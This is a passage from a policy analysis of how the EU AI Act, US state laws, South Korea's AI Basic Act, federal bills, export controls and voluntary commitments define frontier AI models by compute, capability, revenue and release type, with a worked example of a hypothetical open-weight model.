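|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2023 | Specialised and advanced; frontier perhaps later | The developer |
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | All but the most capable | The developer |
| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Those shown to be safe enough | Safety institutes develop thresholds; no assigner named for each model |
| Toh and Jain, 2026 | Tier 1 and part of Tier 2 | Preferably an independent body |
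| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | Green zone, and yellow after precautions | The developer |

Only Toh and Jain clearly recommend taking the decision away from the developer. They suggest that national AI safety institutes certify tiers and that an international standards body publish the criteria. They admit that some developers in some countries would publish their weights anyway.

### Marginal risk

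Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The argument for judging releases by marginal risk is that restricting a release prevents harm only if people couldn't do the same harm in another way. Restrictions also have drawbacks, because open weights let people use a model privately, study it and adapt it to neglected languages. On this view, a government should restrict a release only if there is evidence that the release would add risk.

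In a submission to a US government consultation, the Partnership on AI argued that open models should face special restrictions only for risks that closed models don't pose, or pose to a lesser degree. But open release is irreversible and hard to monitor, and the Partnership thought both facts especially relevant to frontier models, whose dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly. According to Toh and Jain, the agency that ran the consultation concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should prepare to monitor open models and act if necessary.

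People use the term for two different comparisons. The Partnership compares open models with closed ones, while Tse and colleagues compare a new open model with everything already available, including closed models. The results can conflict. An open-weight model that only matches last month's hosted models adds no new ability, but it may be the first version criminals can use without a filter. Counting hosted models as "already available" therefore understates the risk of open releases, unless the hosted models' filters are easy to get around.

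A more serious objection is that small steps add up, as they do under company thresholds with moving baselines. The problem is worse for open weights because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline never falls.

Tse and colleagues accept the objection and suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. But a company has little reason to hold back because of steps its competitors took. A fixed baseline would work better because each developer would have to account for the whole increase.

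Their own scheme has another weakness. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. As the best models improve, a model well below them may still be able to do serious harm. The framework's red lines are meant to cover such a model, but they work only if the lighter tests can detect the danger.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

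A developer can also change a model's abilities to suit the planned release type. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

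This kind of filtering still offers some protection once the weights are public. It may weaken useful abilities, but Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks.

The effect on Kimi was modest, however. Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the rest probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product. Tse and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, and that a model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or through a search tool. An attacker might also recover some of the lost points by fine-tuning the model on descriptions of past cyberattacks, which are easy to find.

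The filtering may also have made Kimi less useful to people who defend computer systems, since they need many of the same skills. Moonshot could have offered them an unfiltered version through a hosted service, but it would have had to train a second model. Tse and colleagues describe research that might remove the need for a second model by confining selected abilities to separate modules during training. A developer could then leave those modules out of the published weights. So far, researchers have shown this only in small models.

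## How laws use these categories

Moonshot decided for itself how much hacking skill to remove from Kimi before publishing the weights. Legislatures that want some control over such decisions need a category that company lawyers can apply, and nearly all have so far started with training compute. The EU also considers a model's abilities and reach, the American states also consider the developer's revenue, and South Korea adds a judgement about risk. Export controls are the main exception, because they depend mostly on how a developer makes a model available.

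| Law | Test | Who applies it first | Main duties | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk category | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | The provider, or the Commission if it designates a model | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Publish reports and a safety framework, report incidents | The legislature |
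| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The developer | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | The legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | The developer | Similar, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | The legislature |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, advanced technology and serious risk | The developer | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | The government, by decree |

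### The European Union

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no compute threshold, so the Commission's guidelines supply one. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The threshold is only a rough guide. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

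The next threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing this threshold, or of knowing that it will, so the two weeks can start before training does. If the provider breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

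A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the provider must demonstrate that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. Article 52 of the Act instead requires the provider to show that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. These two tests could give different results. A two-year-old model may be far less capable than today's best models but still able to help someone plan an attack, so it would pass the first test and fail the second.

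The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include reach: the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test suits hosted models, whose providers have lists of customers, but works badly for public weights, because people who download a model don't normally register as business users. A very popular open-weight model might therefore have hardly any registered users.

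Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. For an original of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to exceed 10^25 FLOP, or about $7 million of computing at Heim and Koessler's prices. A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on virology papers for a few thousand dollars would use far less compute than that. The rule spares thousands of harmless modifiers, but it is based on how much compute a modification uses rather than the capabilities it adds.

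The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects within three months. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. The 10^23 figure is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's own guidelines. Neither figure seems to have changed in 2026. The Center for Data Innovation still gave 10^25 in August, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gave both figures in October.

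There has perhaps been less pressure to move the higher threshold than one would expect from the number of models that meet it. Rijo notes that the 33 models Epoch AI found at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025 came from only 12 developers. The AI Office deals with companies, and a company that has set up an incident-reporting system for one model can presumably use it for the next.

### California, New York and Illinois

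California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. The company, rather than an agency, calculates whether its model qualifies, and the state's attorney general can act if the company gets this wrong.

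Every frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that failed to publish its report would be breaking the law but wouldn't face this fine.

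New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. It covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to train. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions and adopted California's wording, including the $500 million revenue test.

Dropping the $100 million floor widened the category slightly. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the change added training runs just above 10^26 operations, which would have cost too little for California's SB 1047 to cover.

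Dropping distilled models narrowed the Act's coverage more. At the same prices, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations. Under the old text, a model distilled from a frontier model counted if its training took more than that. Now it counts only above 10^26, so a company could train a student model with 5 × 10^25 operations, get much of the teacher's ability and have no duties under the Act for the student. This gap matters more when a different company does the distilling, because a company that built the teacher still has duties for the teacher.

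Even the old text would have missed the cheapest cases, such as DeepSeek's fine-tuning of V3, which cost $10,000 when the floor was $5 million. The provision would also have been hard to enforce, because a company that distils a competitor's model without permission has a strong reason to hide it. It was still worth having for companies that distil openly.

New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), compared with California's usual 15 days. A company that operates in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline. Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

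All three laws are mostly about disclosure. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that a government may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. The law therefore makes companies produce evidence about risks, which later laws can use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, sees signs of a consensus on safety frameworks that companies write and publish.

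Heim and Koessler thought a crude compute threshold was suitable for light duties, and disclosure is one of these. Their reasoning applies less well to Illinois's yearly audits.

Changing California's threshold takes a new law. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes. The EU can act faster, although New York's amendments show that a state legislature can rewrite a definition quickly when there is enough political interest.

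### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a compute threshold, which the government sets by decree. The decree requires at least 10^26 operations in total. The system must also use the most advanced AI technology, and its risks must be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously.

The developer of a system that meets all three must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, the fine matters much less than a possible public dispute with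 the ministry.

In South Korea, a system has to meet every condition, so the extra conditions can only shrink the category. They protect companies from being covered unnecessarily, but also give them two more grounds to argue for exclusion. Korean officials said in January that no existing system qualified, although Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3 passed 10^26 almost a year earlier. The EU's additional criteria instead let the Commission bring in models that used less compute.

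The Act also has rules that don't depend on compute. For example, companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI, and they have extra duties for AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. The Act can therefore cover a product even if the model it is built on is far below 10^26 operations and exempt from the safety rules.

### Bills before Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. Members of Congress have published four main proposals since June 2026, but Congress has passed none of them. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

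| Proposal | Models covered | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | More than 10^26 operations | Published frameworks from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Duties that increase with revenue and AI spending |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline and December draft | "Frontier models" | Government evaluators inside companies |
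| MONITOR Act, December | The "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI, as the sponsor describes it | Government approval before release |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the first of these drafts. U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* defines an AI model as the parameter values or weights that determine a mathematical function. Its compute threshold matches California's, as does its $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to ArcaMax. But the draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the override was aimed at state laws on the development of AI models.

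Seven weeks later, the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act with four others, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold but divides developers into finer categories. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

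All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they release a model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, register and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

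The federal bill's test of size is better than California's. A laboratory with $200 million in yearly revenue and billions from investors would avoid California's heavier duties but could easily be a large developer under the federal bill. But a laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the bill's higher tiers, however much it spent.

The July bill distinguishes less clearly between a model and a system. Its definition of an AI model comes from a 2020 law that defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system". It also counts "adding a new feature" to a model as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving a chatbot the ability to run programs could therefore require a new report even though the weights stay the same. That is sensible, because tools can make a model much more dangerous, but it is hard to reconcile with the June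 draft, in which a model is just its weights.

Releasing a model's weights can also be a substantial modification, so a company that hosts a model for six months and then publishes the weights might have to report twice. This is one of the few places where an American bill explicitly treats a change of release type as a reason to reassess the risks.

The bill would also let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise its thresholds but never lower them. This is odd because the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting them. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is usually a reason to lower a threshold. The rule does protect small developers from being drawn in by a later administration, but it leaves Congress to deal with capable models below 10^26, which a compute threshold already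 handles worst.

Two of its clauses on marginal risk may also cause trouble. Under the first, a model's help with a weapon counts only if the help is "not publicly available". The second excludes information only if the public can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". Suppose a new model gives the same advice on culturing a pathogen as an open-weight model that anyone can download. A developer could argue under the first clause that this help is already public, while a regulator could reply that the second clause stops companies from using each other's models as an excuse. The regulator's reading would prevent the baseline from rising with every release, but the drafters should have excluded other foundation models explicitly in both clauses.

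The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the July bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and violations could cost $10 million a day. The bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

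Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revision with the two newer proposals and find that none of the three would override stronger state laws. They consider the revised act the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. In the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, his office describes the bill's target as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Those are two different categories, as the early definitions of "frontier" showed, and the difference matters more for a licence than for a report. A company that wrongly thinks it is outside a reporting rule can still file the report late, but if it releases a model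 in the mistaken belief that it needs no licence, the unapproved model is already in use, and it can't be recalled if the weights were published.

The SAFE AI Act draft would require models to meet government safety standards and be tested before both internal and external use, so a company couldn't avoid the tests by keeping a model to itself. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier models" without giving a compute figure, and the bill's sponsors say it will adapt as the technology changes.

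The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold companies to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", according to a provision quoted by Hashim and colleagues. No tier in the other bills measures this rate. Unlike a capability threshold, which applies when a model reaches a certain level, the limit could apply to a company whose models are improving too fast, even if none of them is dangerous yet. To set it, the center would need a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of progress, and no existing measure of AI ability provides one. The provision would let the center limit compute or other inputs instead, which would be much easier to check. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, by which time any figure chosen today might be badly out of date.

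### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly concerned chips but also restricted exports of model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from a group of close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

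The rule didn't apply to published weights. A company that wanted to send its model to one customer in Brazil might have needed a licence, but it could have posted the same files on a public website without one. Published weights were exempt because American export controls generally don't cover information that someone has already published, and because a licence is of little use once everyone has the files.

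The rule applied the same reasoning to closed models. It exempted the weights of any closed model that was less capable than the best open-weight one, even if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a better open-weight model, without officials having to update a number. But this also meant that any developer in the world, including a Chinese one, could have loosened American controls. Applying the exemption would also have required deciding which model was better, and different indexes rank models differently.

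China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. It treats the same model differently depending on how foreigners get it:

- If they use it through a website, an app or an API, the controls don't apply.
- If the company deploys a restricted model abroad, it needs a licence.
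- If the technology is already public through an open-source release or a paper, it is exempt.
- If the company is exporting open-source technology that isn't exempt, it can use a simplified licensing procedure.

A Chinese company could thus serve a customer in Frankfurt from a data centre in China without a licence, but might need one to install the same model on a server in Frankfurt. The customer might not notice the difference, but the distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep control of the weights, because in the first case they never leave China.

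The rule for open source is harder to apply. A company's first release of a model's weights presumably needs a licence, even if a simplified one, because the weights are not yet public. The commerce ministry has said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. If officials approved open releases quickly, the draft would change little for a company such as Moonshot, but a slow or unpredictable procedure could make it much harder to publish a leading model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

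Both governments chose not to restrict hosted access, which weakens the controls somewhat. Someone abroad who can send a model enough questions can use the answers to train a student model without any weights crossing a border. But restricting hosted access would also cut off ordinary foreign customers.

### One model under every law

Suppose an American company with $200 million in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose language model called Heron, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company publishes the weights under a standard open-source licence and offers the model everywhere.

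In the EU, Heron is presumed to have systemic risk. An open licence gives no exemption above 10^25 FLOP, so the company has all the duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, as well as evaluations, incident reports and security. The maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than three per cent of the company's revenue ($6 million).

The same company has no duties under the three American state laws, because Heron used about a third of the compute at which they start to apply. For the same reason, it has no safety duties in South Korea or under the June draft or the July FRONTIER Act. The withdrawn American export rule wouldn't have applied either, both because Heron used too little compute and because its weights are public.

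The table changes one fact at a time and shows the result for the three laws and the July bill.

| Change to Heron | EU | California | South Korea's safety rules | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All duties | None | None | None |
| Weights stay on the company's servers | All duties | None | None | None |
| Compute falls to 9 × 10^24 | Copyright policy and data summary | None | None | None |
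| Compute rises to 3.6 × 10^26 | All duties | Lighter duties | Duties, if the other two conditions hold | At least the lowest tier |
| Revenue rises to $600 million | All duties | None | None | None |

Keeping the weights private changes nothing in this table, although it greatly affects what the company can do if something goes wrong. Under European law, release type matters only for models below the systemic-risk line. If the company trained Heron with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and kept the weights private, it would also have to write documentation for regulators and customers and appoint a representative in the EU.

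In California, the company's revenue matters only if Heron is above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Below it, tripling revenue from $200 million to $600 million has no effect. Above it, the same increase means the company must publish a framework and risks fines. With revenue of $200 million and the 3.6 × 10^26 version of Heron, the company would have only the lighter duties. It could still be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years, because its revenue over that time would be well above $50 million.

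The company might also try to have Heron removed from the EU's category. Leading models in late 2026 are estimated to use 10^27 FLOP, about 28 times as much compute as Heron used. If Heron performs correspondingly worse, the company has a reasonable case under the Center for Data Innovation's reading of the rebuttal. Under the wording of Article 52, it would have to say more about danger, and the Commission could answer that nobody can withdraw Heron's weights once released. If the Commission accepted the company's argument, the open-source exemption would apply again, and the company would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

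Now suppose that the company distilled Heron from a teacher, another company's frontier model, by training it on that model's answers. New York's original text would have covered Heron if the teacher met the old definition, because Heron's 3.6 × 10^25 operations cost about $25 million, five times the minimum for distilled models. The amended text doesn't cover Heron, regardless of what it learned from the teacher. The EU's result doesn't change, because Heron's own training compute is above 10^25 operations.

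Another company might download Heron and fine-tune it to be better at virology. The EU would count that company as a provider only if the fine-tuning used more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train Heron. If it used 10^22 FLOP, the company would have no duties as a model provider in the EU and none under the American state laws. Heron's developer would still have to anticipate such modifications when it assessed the model's risks.

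If a Chinese company had built Heron, China's draft could require a simplified licence for the first release of the weights, provided the model used a listed technology. A customer in Paris could use a hosted version without a licence. The European duties would stay the same in both cases, because the AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

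## How voluntary commitments use these categories

An American company like Heron's developer may have made promises about its models even if it has no duties under the state laws. Governments have collected such promises from AI companies since 2023. Regulators can't fine a company for breaking most of them, but the definitions still matter, because a company doesn't have to do anything to keep a promise that covers none of its models.

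### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Their promises included having both employees and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting unreleased weights, and publishing reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024.

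Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of released models. The companies could therefore keep selling all five without new tests. Llama 2, which Meta had published three days earlier, was also outside the scope because it was weaker than GPT-4.

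What this scope covers over time depends on the word "current", which is as ambiguous as "today's" in the Bletchley Declaration. If it means July 2023, the pledge now covers small models that run on a laptop, and signatories would have to arrange outside testing for products that worry nobody. If it means the time of each release, a company whose models were always slightly behind the best would never have to test anything under the pledge, however dangerous its models became.

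Unlike the word "frontier", a named product such as GPT-4 gives anyone something specific to compare a new model with. But people can make that comparison only while they can still use the old product, and OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. The word "overall" is also vague, since a new model might be much better than GPT-4 at hacking but slightly worse at poetry.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on public evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but outsiders can't distinguish that from poor security.

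### Seoul: a promise to set thresholds

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

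The signatories share a definition of "frontier AI", but each company chooses its own thresholds. It may base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the way people will use the model. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The commitments don't limit how high a threshold can be. If two companies built equally dangerous models, one could shelve its model and the other could release its own without either breaking the commitments.

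In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its list did not include the other eight signatories: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. xAI had met the deadline only with a draft and published a final version in August 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, co-wrote its framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline.

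In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 35%. The criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, whose requirements are stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. But SaferAI also found that companies generally failed to specify the level of capability at which they would pause development, even though they had promised something very close to this in Seoul.

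A signatory can also change its framework later. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and turned its strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry. This is in tension with a promise to stop if risks become intolerable, though Anthropic could reply that each signatory decides what "intolerable" means.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's mandatory duties. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions.

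The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories have to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one they normally define "systemic risk tiers", which must meet three conditions:

- The tiers are based on the model's capabilities, though they may also take in its tendencies or estimates of risk.
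- It is possible to measure whether a model has reached them.
- At least one tier lies above the level the model has reached.

The company also has to explain which tiers it considers acceptable, allow a safety margin, and estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

The last condition on the list deals with a common problem, which is that models exceed the top of a fixed scale. If a company has two tiers for cyberattacks and its next model passes both, it has to define a third rather than just report that the model is in the top tier.

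Each company still writes its own tiers, so the Code doesn't make tiers comparable across companies. But unlike under the Seoul commitments, the AI Office gets a copy of each framework, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the underlying legal duty.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list. IBM and Mistral, which METR had not counted among companies with published policies, must now give the AI Office a framework for any model they have with systemic risk.

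### Executive Order 14409

The newest American scheme is voluntary on paper and uses a test that nobody outside a small group can see. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The order, which appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

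1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
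4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

This is a capability tier with no compute threshold. A small, cheaply trained model with excellent hacking skills could qualify, even though it would fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the state laws. However, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered, or test this itself once the model exists.

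The 30 days in the order come before release to partners, although *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as coming before public release. A period tied to public release would never have started for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never planned to offer that model to the public.

Even under the order's own wording, the time period doesn't begin for a model that never leaves the company. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien urges the NSA to cover such models anyway. His colleague Theo Bearman wants the test to include biological and other weapons, as well as AI that automates research. Under the current order, a model that could replace a weapons specialist but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

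### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August and presented it to companies at the White House three days later. The public knows its contents only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release rather than early ones.

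If these reports are right, the framework added a relative tier, a judgement about harm and a release type to the order's single test of ability. The table shows the difference this could make, assuming the order's cyber test still applies.

| New model | June order alone | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading hosted model with strong hacking skills | Covered | Covered |
| Hosted model that only matches last year's best at hacking | Covered if above the secret threshold | Perhaps not, because it isn't state of the art |
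| Hosted specialist in hacking, mediocre at everything else | Covered if above the threshold | Depends on what has to be state of the art |
| Open-weight model with strong hacking skills | Covered if above the threshold | Not covered |
| Leading biology model that can't hack | Not covered | Not covered |

Without an official definition, people use familiar ones. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models, in almost the same words as the Bletchley Declaration, as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. That definition doesn't mention hacking, so it would cover a leading chatbot that is bad at hacking and miss a model specialized for it.

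*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Axios reported a clause under which nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. The clause makes sense because nobody can recall released weights, but that also makes it harder to defend exempting open models from review before release.

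One defense of the exemption is that the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a voluntary American scheme would not have reached them anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That is true of Moonshot and Alibaba, which make those models, but not of Amazon, an American company that also publishes weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

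Open-weight developers aren't sure the exemption helps them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that they will face fewer obstacles, but that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some of these companies don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. A company that plans to host a model for two weeks and then publish the weights would have particular trouble, since its model would still be closed on the day of review.

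### How voluntary is it?

In July, before the framework was finished, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues instead that the order in practice created an involuntary system of approval before release, and the more left-wing Center for American Progress agrees. Both point to the government's restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, imposed ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and to the limited launch of GPT-5.6.

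The critics have the stronger argument about large American developers. A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product for nearly three weeks will probably not refuse a 30-day review. The gaps are more likely among companies with less to lose by displeasing the US government. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has no general legal power to make companies hand over models, so it relies on pressure and on the value to companies of advertising a completed review.

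### Has the government published it?

It had not by 13 October, the date of the most recent account of its status, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), but the White House chose to withhold it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

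On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, and that he learned little except that two senior White House technology officials were involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

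### What needs to be secret

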